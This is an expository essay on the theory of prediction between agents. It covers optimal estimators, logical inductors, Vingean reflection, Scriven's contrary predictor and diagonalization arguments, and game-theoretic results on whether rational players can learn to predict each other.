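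A computer can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would give the answer. A better example of a hard problem is the RSA target from Kearns and Valiant's work, which is whether an encrypted number was originally even or odd. If the encryption is secure, always estimating 50% is optimal. Showing that an estimator is optimal usually requires a proof that no fast method does better, and such proofs are hard to find.

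Kosoy therefore proves that optimal estimators exist but does not construct them. In the most general result, each estimator receives an advice string, which may depend on the size k but not on the particular input. With advice of about log₂ k bits, or ten bits for k = 1,000, an optimal estimator exists for every estimation problem. For each size, the proof uses as advice the program with the smallest error among those of the permitted length and running time. Such a program exists because there are finitely many candidates, and the proof does not need to identify it. The difficult part is defining "small improvement" so that polynomially more resources never bring more than a small improvement.

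The predictor does not need advice if it can efficiently generate inputs together with answers that are right on average. In the RSA case, it can pick numbers and encrypt them. It then learns from these examples as an ordinary learning algorithm would. If the permitted program length is ten bits, Kosoy's estimator generates 10⁴ examples, tries all of the roughly 2,000 programs of that length or less on them, and uses the one with the smallest error.

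### The same digit of π under both theories

In the earlier example, a player shows heads when a far digit of π is a 7. If a referee picks the digit's position at random from all numbers with k digits, an estimator that always outputs 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always outputting 50% and 0.1 for always outputting zero. If no polynomial-time program does noticeably better than 0.09, the constant 10% is optimal. Kosoy's method of generating examples does not help here, because finding the correct digits is the slow part.

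Given a fixed series of digit positions, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, a logical inductor's price for each one approaches 10 cents on schedule if the traders find no pattern. If a fast method to predict the digits exists, the inductor will eventually start using it without outside intervention, whereas the constant estimator will stop being optimal and someone will have to replace it.

The estimator's advantage is speed. The constant 10% takes no time to compute, and even an estimator with a long program runs in polynomial time once it has its advice. However, an estimator only has to be good on average, so it may be badly wrong on positions the referee almost never picks. The inductor must eventually be right about every position in its series, but this may take impractically long.

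They also disagree about which statements should be given a probability. Kosoy finds it reasonable to give one to "7614829 is prime", because a direct test would settle it by a known time. The case seems much weaker for "there are no odd perfect numbers" (odd numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors), because a search might never settle it. Logical inductors assign probabilities to both. The disagreement rarely matters for predicting a target's next move, because if the target acts on time, its move settles the question.

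### Choosing an option without computing its value

A predictor usually wants forecasts to guide its actions, but a logical inductor doesn't choose actions or decide which questions are worth working on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses choice directly. Its agent considers hypotheses that specify promised rewards for particular choices. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised high rewards are delivered.

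Suppose the agent can choose in each round between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a digit far into the decimal expansion of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts earnings of 30 cents a round, while another recommends the cash and predicts 15. Over many tests the ticket pays an average of about 10 cents a round, less than the first hypothesis predicted, so the agent takes the cash. It doesn't have to compute the digit before choosing or assign a probability to any mathematical statement.

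The tests can become rarer over time, so they need not reduce the agent's average reward by much. But this only works if the agent can recover from a bad test. Against grim trigger, an agent that tests every hypothesis will sooner or later defect and lose the other player's cooperation for good.

One motive for the theory is that agents in games have to reason about others who are predicting them. Contradictions arise if such agents are assumed to know every logical truth and their environment can contain descriptions of them. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play one another.

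### Forecasting the result but not the moves

A spectator can expect Garry Kasparov to beat a weaker player without knowing any of his moves. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not work out its moves by hand, even though they had its source code. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they could still conclude from how it searched through possible games that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

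This kind of reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It is enough to decide whether to run a chess program or which player to bet on, if one knows the agent's goal as well as its skill. If Deep Blue had been built to lose, a spectator who knew only its strength would have bet on the wrong side.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, made this a research topic. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it beside logical uncertainty among the problems of designing reliable agents. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, concerns an agent that reasons about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent cannot list what its successor will do, so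 it may be able to make only general claims about the successor's actions. For example, it might try to show that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action serves their common goal.

The agent still needs a reason to believe what its successor proves. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* identifies this as the main difficulty, because an agent cannot formally trust that everything it believes is true. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, by which a proof system of the usual kind that can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" can also prove X. A system that could prove that implication for every X could therefore prove every falsehood.

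Logical inductors offer a partial solution by assigning probabilities to statements. Roughly speaking, if an inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95%, it would give the statement at least 95% now, even if it had previously considered the statement unlikely. It can also learn to assign high probabilities to another source's claims before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had checked enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he could reasonably believe new ones before anyone had a proof. The corresponding theorem requires that the source produces its claims efficiently and that all of them are provable. It does not establish how many claims one must check first.

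Expecting a stronger agent to win does not help anyone play against it. A chess player who is sure of losing to Deep Blue still cannot prepare a reply to its twentieth move. In matching pennies, a player who expects a stronger opponent to win most rounds does not know which side of the coin to show.

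## An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted

Some agents work out what a predictor will forecast and then do something else. Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that nobody can predict such an agent, however much they know about it.

Forecasts often fail because the target learns of them. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to insure his car. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident and starts to drive more carefully. But the main argument concerns a predictor that keeps its forecast to itself. The target knows everything the predictor knows, so it can reach the same forecast on its own and then falsify it. There are three conditions:

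1. The target chooses rationally between at least two options and could take any of them.
2. It cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option it takes. If its options are worth between 3 and 5 points when the predictor foresees them, a surprise must be worth more than 2 extra points.
3. It knows what information the predictor has, and it has time to work out what follows from that information before it must choose.

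Suppose the predictor's information implies that the target will choose option A. The target would draw the same conclusion and choose another option, so the forecast would be false. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none.

Scriven compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No matter how much one strengthens a system of axioms for arithmetic, there is still some statement it cannot prove. Similarly, a predictor with more information can predict some choices it could not before, but a target with the same information can still avoid being predicted.

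Scriven counts only forecasts that the predictor has grounds for, not lucky guesses. Forecasting percentages doesn't help the predictor either. If it forecasts that the target will choose A r% of the time, the target can choose A (100 − r)% of the time, or some other percentage if r is 50. However, when predictors make different forecasts, a target with n options can prove at most n − 1 of them wrong at once. For example, if the target has two options and two predictors make opposite forecasts, one of them must be right.

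The target could also choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of success. A target that works out the forecast and avoids it removes that chance, but the advantage over choosing at random shrinks as n grows. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country that concentrates its missile defences on one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time, and with five cities, 15%.

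### The time each side needs

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the argument depends on an unstated assumption, which they call the Compatibility Premise, that the predictor and the target can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough time to work out what the target will do, because a failure caused by running out of time would not show that the target is unpredictable in principle. The target needs enough time to work out what the predictor will forecast. But the more calculation either of them does, the more the other needs to do to follow it.

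Suppose running a copy of a program takes twice as many steps as the program itself, and a target that runs out of time shows heads. A target with a limit of 1,000 steps can run a predictor that takes 400, because the copy needs only 800, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor with 3,000 steps can run this target in 2,000, find that it runs out of time and shows heads, and predict heads. A target with 7,000 steps could run that predictor and again do the opposite.

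For every predictor, then, there could be a target that escapes it, and for every target there could be a predictor that succeeds. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims but reject Scriven's stronger claim that a single target could escape every possible predictor. They also reject the common suggestion that the predictor could succeed by reversing its forecast, because the target copies and falsifies the final forecast however many times the predictor reverses it.

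Lewis and Richardson reject the Compatibility Premise mainly because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which will not persuade anyone who accepts that conclusion. A more direct reason is that the premise leads to a contradiction. If the predictor and the target both finished their calculations without error, the forecast would be right because the predictor calculated correctly, and wrong because the target did the opposite. No pair of time limits can therefore allow both to finish. Scriven could reply that this leaves the predictor with no forecast to make, but in the example a predictor that fails with 400 steps succeeds with 3,000, so there is a forecast to make.

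Scriven could instead allow the target to postpone its choice until it finishes its calculation. Lewis and Richardson argue that the predictor should then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could too, and the contradiction would return. So neither ever finishes, and the target never makes the choice that the predictor was supposed to forecast.

### Forecasts that the target can read

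Computing time matters much less if the target can read the forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that is given a forecast of whether it will flash its red or green light, then flashes the other one. The box needs almost no computing power, yet no predictor that has to give it the forecast can be right, however fast the predictor is.

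Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write this as an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the box makes A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. A box that always flashed the colour it received would make every forecast correct.

Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact election forecast that comes true even though voters respond to it. Suppose a candidate would get 70% of the vote after a forecast of zero and loses 3 points for every 10 points in the forecast. If the pollster announces 53.8%, the candidate loses about 16.2 points and gets about 53.8%. This works because the vote changes smoothly with the forecast. Scriven's counterexample is a candidate whose supporters desert him as soon as a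 forecast says he will win. If he gets 55% after any forecast of 50% or less, and 45% after any higher one, the pollster cannot even announce the right winner.

A predictor facing the red-green box may know what the box will do. Suppose the predictor has a rule to print 0 whenever it finds no correct answer. It can then work out that it will print 0 and that the action will be 1. But if it printed 1 instead, it would still be wrong, because the action would then be 0. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the predictor can store the correct answer in memory, as long as it does not reveal it. This is a limit on what the predictor can announce, and neither a larger model class nor more computation would remove it.

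If the forecast is hidden, the target has to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation, and whether it can do so before acting depends on its speed. Rummens and Cuypers argue that Lewis and Richardson were wrong to treat speed as relevant. They are right about revealed forecasts, but they regard the difference between revealing a forecast and letting the target calculate it as minor.

Philosophers have also asked how the box is possible in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could therefore predict the whole future. What would happen if this intelligence had to feed its forecast to the box?

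Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe could know enough to be Laplace's intelligence, because light that had not reached the predictor when it made its forecast can still reach the box before the box acts. Others attribute the failed prediction to measurement errors. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that a box can be insensitive to small errors, for example by flashing green whenever a lever is within a certain range. He thinks the puzzle is better explained by what laws of nature are. If laws are only summaries of everything that ever happens, the box's future behaviour helps determine the laws, and a predictor may be unable to know them in advance.

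Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the puzzle can be resolved without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This seems right for the red-green box. If the box receives a forecast from someone else, a second predictor that has access to that forecast and doesn't reveal its own to the box can easily predict the light.

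### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

If the predictor is a program that always produces a forecast, a target can run that program and do the opposite. Scriven's argument then becomes a theorem that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of moves that the predictor gets wrong in every round. Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a general rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

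Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever side of the coin the target has shown more often so far, and heads if there is a tie. The counts start tied, so the predictor forecasts heads and the contrary target shows tails. Tails now leads, so the predictor forecasts tails and the target shows heads. This restores the tie, so the target alternates between tails and heads forever, and the predictor is wrong every time.

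A slightly better predictor catches this pattern. It takes the target's latest move, finds the last time the target made that move before, and forecasts whatever came next on that occasion. If the target has not made the move before, it forecasts heads. Against the alternating target it is wrong only in rounds 1 and 3. But it has a contrary target of its own:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
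|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | H | H | T | H | H | T | T | H | H | T | T |
| Target's move | T | T | H | T | T | H | H | T | T | H | H |

From round 4 on, this target repeats tails, tails, heads, heads. Another program could easily predict that sequence, but a different target would do the opposite of whatever that program predicts.

Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that forecasting probabilities does not avoid the problem. The target can work out the predictor's probability for heads and show whichever side the predictor rates less likely. The predictor then never gives the actual move noticeably more than a 50% chance. If the predictor always forecasts even odds, the target can show tails in every round, and the predictor will miss even that simple pattern.

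### Defeating every predictor within a time limit

A contrary target takes longer over each move than its predictor, because it has to run the predictor first. The time hierarchy theorem shows that it needs only somewhat longer, and that one target can defeat every predictor that keeps within a given time limit. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965. In matching pennies, the target would do the following in each round:

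1. Pick a program from a numbered list of all programs, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each one comes up infinitely often.
2. Run it on the moves so far for at most T steps, where T may grow from round to round.
3. Show tails if the program forecasts heads, and heads otherwise.

Any predictor that finishes within T steps is wrong whenever its turn comes. Running a copy of a program and counting its steps takes extra time, but the standard construction needs only roughly T × log₂ T steps in total, ignoring constant factors. When T is one million, that is about 20 million steps.

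This method is called diagonalization, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails. If the sequences on a list are written one below another, a new sequence can be formed by going down the diagonal and reversing the first entry of the first sequence, the second entry of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place.

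Unlike the results about pseudorandom targets, the theorem does not rest on any unproven assumption. Its conclusion is also weaker. A given predictor may be right in every round except those when its turn comes, whereas an efficient predictor facing a pseudorandom target does no better than chance in any round. A predictor with enough time to run the contrary target can get every round right. The theorem is compatible with Lewis and Richardson's view that no target defeats every predictor, because the contrary target defeats only the predictors within a given time limit.

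### Why a general predictor must be complex

Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, Legg asks what it takes to learn all the simple ones. He measures the complexity K of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some round on, all its forecasts are right. The theorem states that if a predictor p learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n, then

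K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

The proof uses the contrary sequence for p. A program for this sequence needs only p and fixed instructions for running p and reversing its forecasts, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. Since p gets this sequence wrong in every round, it does not learn it. The sequence's complexity must therefore be greater than n, so K(p) + c is also greater than n. If the fixed instructions take 100 bits, for example, a 900-bit predictor must fail on some sequence with complexity of at most 1,000 bits.

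Some predictors come close to this bound. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough. Most of these bits store the number of programs of at most 1,000 bits that produce moves forever. The predictor runs all programs of at most 1,000 bits side by side until that number of them have produced enough moves to cover the next round. It then predicts the next move of one whose earlier moves match the target's record. After enough rounds, only the correct sequence still matches.

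No program can compute the stored number for every n. If one could, a short predictor could work the number out instead of storing it, and the theorem rules such predictors out. Legg shows that every consistent formal system also has a limit on n above which it cannot prove, for any particular predictor, that the predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system.

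A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. If a target makes a million random moves and then shows heads forever, its sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always forecasts heads will be right on every move after the first million.

The sequences that do need complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth move takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, with at most finitely many exceptions. After n moves, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts using the first one that matches the moves so far. After 30 moves, it must run about 2 billion programs for about 2 billion steps each, which would take 146 years at a billion steps a second. If a target computes its moves reasonably quickly, its predictor can therefore be a short program, and the obstacle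 is the time that program takes to run.

### How a predictor can block the construction

The contrary target has to know or compute the forecast before it acts. Secrecy, speed and private randomness can each prevent this.

Suppose the target believes that the predictor forecasts the majority move, so it alternates between tails and heads. If the predictor is secretly using the better rule from the second example, its forecasts will be right in every round from the fourth on. Scriven accepts that a predictor can succeed against a target that is wrong about what the predictor knows. But he expects the target to discover its mistake when the predictor acts on its forecasts, after which the target can correct its model or choose at random. He therefore advises a predictor with secret information to save it for when the stakes are high.

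A faster predictor can simulate the target until it finishes, as the predictor with 3,000 steps did. The target doesn't have time to simulate the predictor, whose calculation includes the target's own, so it must use a default move, which the predictor can foresee. This method works only while the forecast stays hidden from the target, and it would not work against the red-green box.

A predictor can also toss a coin in private and forecast whichever side comes up. Even a target with access to the predictor's whole program cannot work out the result, so the predictor wins half the rounds of matching pennies on average. The coin has to be fair, because if it came up heads 70% of the time, the target would show tails and the predictor would win only 30% of the rounds. Against a target limited to polynomial time, a pseudorandom generator with a secret key would do almost as well. Reflective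 oracles, which are idealized devices that let programs query one another's behaviour, also use randomness to avoid contradictions of this kind.

### Ranking agents by who predicts whom

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka's post *Diagonalization* proposed a way to compare agents in a conflict. One agent is strictly more competent than another if it can predict, as often as it likes, everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. Habryka admits that this is an extreme assumption that runs into the limits of computability. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one as part of its environment. It goes through its own possible actions, works out how the weaker agent would respond to each, and picks the action with the best result.

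The weaker agent can only choose the option with the best worst case. It can do more against a less powerful opponent, because that opponent has to build a model of the agent, run the model and search for inputs that produce the desired behaviour. The agent can hide information about itself, ignore information that the opponent controls, or act unpredictably. One commenter warned that erratic behaviour would backfire against an opponent that could predict everything, because each additional thing the agent might do is another behaviour to exploit, and that a small set of fixed routines would be safer.

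Habryka uses rock-paper-scissors to argue that two agents cannot both predict each other perfectly and play the best reply. If A predicts that B will play rock, A plays paper. B predicts this and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong. The same contradiction follows whatever A predicts, because no two fixed moves are best replies to each other.

The post originally claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second can never predict the first. Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments that this follows only if one of them acts contrary to the other's prediction, and Habryka revised the argument. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each correctly predict that the other will keep right, and neither has a reason to do otherwise. Nesov drew the same lesson from the halting problem. It has no general solution because a program could run any proposed decider and do the opposite,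 but we can often prove that a particular program halts.

Nesov also doubted that agents can usefully be ordered by size. A Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, so each produces the other's complete code, though neither is bigger in any relevant sense. Two agents may therefore not need to store literal copies of each other, and they can sometimes avoid an endless loop of running each other by proving things about each other's code.

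Habryka replied that he had not meant to put all agents in a strict order, and that he found "bigger" and "smaller" useful for picturing the extreme case. Nesov noted that even in that case, a contrary agent need not be the bigger one. A supercomputer cannot correctly predict the red-green box if it has to show the box its forecast. An agent can even prevent itself from predicting its own choice, by resolving to do the opposite of whatever it concludes it will do.

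## Two rational players who learn from each other's moves

Unlike Scriven's target, who set out to be unpredictable, players in a repeated game usually just want a high payoff. Each would benefit from predicting the other, but trying to can make both harder to predict. A player chooses a move based on a forecast of what the opponent will do. The opponent sees the move, learns from it, and may then behave differently from what the player had come to expect. As Young (2007) puts it in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, learning changes the thing to be learned. Game theorists have studied this problem for players with unlimited computing power, who can work out the best response to any belief they hold.

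### The grain of truth condition

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which two rational players learn to predict each other. In an infinitely repeated game, each player starts with a prior over the strategies the opponent might use. A strategy gives the probability of each move after every possible history of play. Each player chooses a best response to their prior and updates the prior by Bayes' rule. If both priors give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses, then with probability one each player's forecasts approach the true probabilities of the other's moves. This condition on the priors is called a grain of truth.

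This follows from the guarantee that a Bayesian predictor's total loss is never much greater than that of any hypothesis to which it gave positive probability. For a strategy that starts with probability 1/1024, the difference is at most 10 bits. Forecasting even odds when the opponent is certain to show heads adds one bit to the predictor's loss, so on average this can happen in at most ten rounds.

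When two players forecast each other's moves accurately and respond optimally, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. They don't need to learn each other's whole strategy. For example, two players who always cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may predict each other's moves perfectly but be wrong about how the other would react to a defection.

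A slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity, is also enough. It requires each player's prior to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies in use. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, call this innocuous in games with finitely many rounds but stronger in infinite ones, where it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time. For example, a player who thinks the opponent is tossing a coin, and considers every bias equally likely, gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 40%, although this is certain if the coin's bias is 40%. The player's forecasts would still approach 40%, so prediction sometimes succeeds without either condition.

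### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a game that shows how the condition can fail. Two players, A and B, play matching pennies once a day for the following prizes.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

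If the prize were always a dollar and both players wanted only money, they would know that the only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time. But here neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose that A values winning the ice cream at 1.2 points, B values winning the chips at 1.2, and every other gain or cost is 1 point. If both care only about the current round, then in equilibrium A shows heads 11/21 of the time (52.4%) and B shows heads 10/21 of the time (47.6%). Each player's odds leave the other indifferent between heads and tails.

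Now suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After seeing k heads in t rounds, a player forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). In Foster and Young's example of ten rounds, A has shown heads six times and B five times. B therefore forecasts that A will show heads with probability 7/12, or 58.3%. This is above 52.4%, so B is certain to show tails. A forecasts that B will show heads with probability 50%, which is above 47.6%, so A is certain to show heads. Both forecasts are far from the true probabilities of heads, which are 1 for A and 0 for B.

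More rounds do not solve the problem, because each player keeps predicting a coin toss while the other almost always has a definite best move. Each player's model class includes coins of every bias, even the equilibrium bias, but it does not include a player who counts the opponent's past moves and responds to them, as both players do. This is a representational limit, and neither prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that neither assigns positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

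### Why a better learning rule does not help

In the same ten rounds, B alternated perfectly between tails and heads. A player with a larger model class would have noticed the pattern and predicted tails for round 11. But if B is also a good predictor, she foresees that A will show tails to match, and shows heads instead. As in Habryka's rock-paper-scissors example, no two definite moves are best replies to each other. For both to predict well, at least one must choose at random, and the other must know the approximate odds.

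A rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose B's learning rule gives a 12.7% chance that A will show heads. B is then indifferent only if her values for the four prizes satisfy one exact equation. After ten rounds there are 1,048,576 possible histories, so the rule can produce at most that many forecasts, each with its own equation. If B's values come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the current round cannot learn equilibria that require randomizing.

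Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The underlying game is a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and every equilibrium gives each action positive probability.
2. Before play begins, a small random amount changes each payoff once and for all. These amounts are independent and come from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.
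3. Both players maximize their expected payoffs exactly. Each has a discount factor below one, which is the weight they give to a point in the next round relative to a point now.
4. Their forecasts depend only on the moves they have observed.

If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecasts and the true probabilities goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The manuscript version claims that at least one player forecasts badly in almost every round, but the published abstract claims only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time", which is closer to what the theorem establishes.

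The theorem holds for any priors the players have. Together with Kalai and Lehrer's result, it implies that for almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player's prior lacks a grain of truth. If the random amounts are normally distributed instead, prediction can fail in any finite game, because large changes to the payoffs are possible and any game has some chance of turning into one like matching pennies.

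### The proof for patient players

Patient players might avoid randomizing by making their moves depend on each other's earlier moves, in a way that both can predict. Foster and Young's proof rules this out. For matching pennies with payoffs near 1 and −1, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that, with positive probability, both players learn to predict. Then for any number m there is a history after which both players' forecasts are very likely to be nearly right for the next m rounds.
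2. Each player can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin every round. Their payoffs sum to about zero and their forecasts are nearly right, so neither can expect much more than zero.
3. If A were almost certain to show heads in the next round, B would foresee it. She could show tails, win about 1 point, and toss a fair coin from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about 0.1 on a scale where winning every round is worth 1. If λ is small enough, that is more than step 2 allows. A must therefore randomize, and by the same argument so must B. This holds in each of the m rounds.
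4. A must then be indifferent between showing heads in all m rounds and showing tails in all m rounds, with the best possible play afterwards in each case.
5. Now imagine adding a bonus w to A's payoff whenever A shows heads. With a discount factor of 0.9 and m = 7, this adds at least 0.52w to the value of starting with seven heads. It adds at most 0.48w to the value of starting with seven tails, because A can collect the bonus only later. The gap between the two plans therefore grows with w, and at most one value of w makes it zero.
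6. Payoffs from a continuous distribution have probability zero of hitting that value. The list of possible finite histories is countable, so the probability is still zero when all histories are taken together.

Step 5 relies on A's forecasts staying the same when A's payoffs change. They do, because A's payoffs carry no information about B's. The argument also depends on exact optimization, because a player willing to randomize between almost equally good options would not need to satisfy any exact equation.

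### Model classes that leave out their own best responses

Foster and Young's players do not know each other's payoffs. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, finds a related conflict when players do know them. In many games, if players optimize given sufficiently diverse beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

Nachbar's simplest example is ordinary matching pennies in which each player believes that the other uses one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. Each strategy has positive probability, so a player who faced any of them would learn to predict it. But none of the three is a best response to this belief, because a best response has to use what the player learns. One best response for A, who wants to match, is to copy B's first move from the second round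 on, and one for B is to play the opposite of A's first move from the second round on.

Suppose both follow these plans and both start with heads. From round 2 on, A shows heads and B shows tails. After round 2, A has seen B show both heads and tails. Only the fair coin in A's model class could do that, so A forecasts even odds in every later round and loses all of them. A sees no reason to change, because every move is equally good against a fair coin. More data cannot correct the mistake, because A's model class does not contain "heads once, then tails forever".

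Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a paper published in its final form in 2005, proves that for many games no model class has all three of the following properties:

- **Learnable.** If both players use strategies in the class, their forecasts become accurate.
- **Consistent.** The class contains a strategy for each player that is a best response, or very nearly one, to that player's belief.
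- **Diverse.** If the class contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same program with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomizes, it contains a similar one that does not. Both players' strategies come from similar classes.

In matching pennies, diversity means that for any strategy for A in the class that does not randomize, B's class contains a strategy that makes A lose every round. Nachbar calls this the evil twin of A's strategy. Since the class is learnable, A would come to predict the evil twin and see that its own strategy loses every round, while tossing a coin would break even. A's strategy is therefore not a best response to a belief that allows for the evil twin. Randomizing does not help, because a random choice is optimal only if every move it might select is optimal. The class therefore contains no best response, and rational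 players will choose strategies outside it.

The strategies that remember only the last few rounds form a diverse class, as do those that a finite automaton can carry out and those that a computer program can carry out. A best response to a belief over such a class has to allow for many possible opponents, so it tends to be more complicated than any of them. Ben-Porath's predictor similarly needed far more states than the automata it could beat. Adding more complicated strategies to the class makes the best responses more complicated too. Including every strategy would restore consistency, but the class would no longer be learnable, because for any forecasting rule there is a strategy that does the opposite of what is forecast, as in Putnam's construction. Reflective oracles offer another way to build a class that contains its own best responses.

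A class containing only the fair coin is learnable and consistent in matching pennies, but using it assumes that both players already expect the equilibrium. Nachbar accepts that learning can succeed, but argues that caution and rationality alone cannot explain its success, because the players' beliefs must already be partly coordinated before the game starts. The result does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma when players are impatient, because defecting is then the best response to any belief.

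Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires too much, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies in the class that a rational opponent would use. Suppose two players both gain if they choose different actions and get nothing if they choose the same one. The evil twin of "always heads" is then also "always heads", which leaves both players with nothing. A rational opponent who expected heads would not play it, so a player does not need to be able to learn to predict it. Norman shows that under this weaker requirement, players can learn to predict each other in many coordination games. His argument does not extend to matching pennies, where the evil twin wins every round and a rational opponent therefore has good reason to keep playing it.

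### Equilibrium on average

Players who treat each other as coins of unknown bias are in effect using fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of past moves and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, these frequencies approach the equilibrium even though neither player randomizes. An observer who looks only at the frequencies might conclude that both players had learned the equilibrium.

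The order of the moves, however, follows a pattern. Suppose the prize is always a dollar, A starts as if B had already shown 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and B starts as if A had shown 2 heads and 1.5 tails. A then shows 3 tails in a row, then 7 heads, then 11 tails, while B shows 1 tail, then 5 heads, then 9 tails. The runs keep getting longer, and anyone who noticed this could predict almost every move, but the players don't notice because they keep only totals.

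Totals can also hide a complete failure to coordinate. In the game where both players gain by choosing different actions, if each starts as if the other had already shown 1 head and 1.5 tails, both show heads, then both show tails, and so on forever. Each forecasts close to even odds and expects to succeed about half the time, but they never succeed. In some larger games, even the totals never settle. Nachbar notes that play then cycles in ways that are obvious to an outside analyst but not to the players.

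### Players who are not quite rational

Foster and Young later found learning rules that do better by giving up exact rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), each player adopts a hypothesis about the opponent and plays a nearly best reply to it. From time to time the player tests the hypothesis against recent moves and, if it fails, replaces it with a new one chosen at random. At least 1 − ε of the time, the players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than ε by switching. The players need no prior knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs.

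Foster and Young's earlier theorem does not apply to these players because they can randomize between options that are only nearly equal in value. Nachbar's does not apply because they are not Bayesian. Near-optimal play alone would not be enough, since Nachbar's 2003 result also covers Bayesian players who optimize only approximately. These players redraw hypotheses at random, so they can reach new ones at any time, whereas a Bayesian can never adopt a hypothesis that started with probability zero.

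However, players throw away what they have learned whenever they reject a hypothesis, and they find good hypotheses only by chance. If a random guess is close enough one time in ten, two players who guess independently will both be close about once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt must last long enough for a test. Even good hypotheses occasionally fail a test by chance, so the players sometimes leave equilibrium and have to search again. In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) also let players redraw their beliefs without a failed test, but less often the better the players are doing. Yang and Wu prove that play converges to a set of approximate equilibria.

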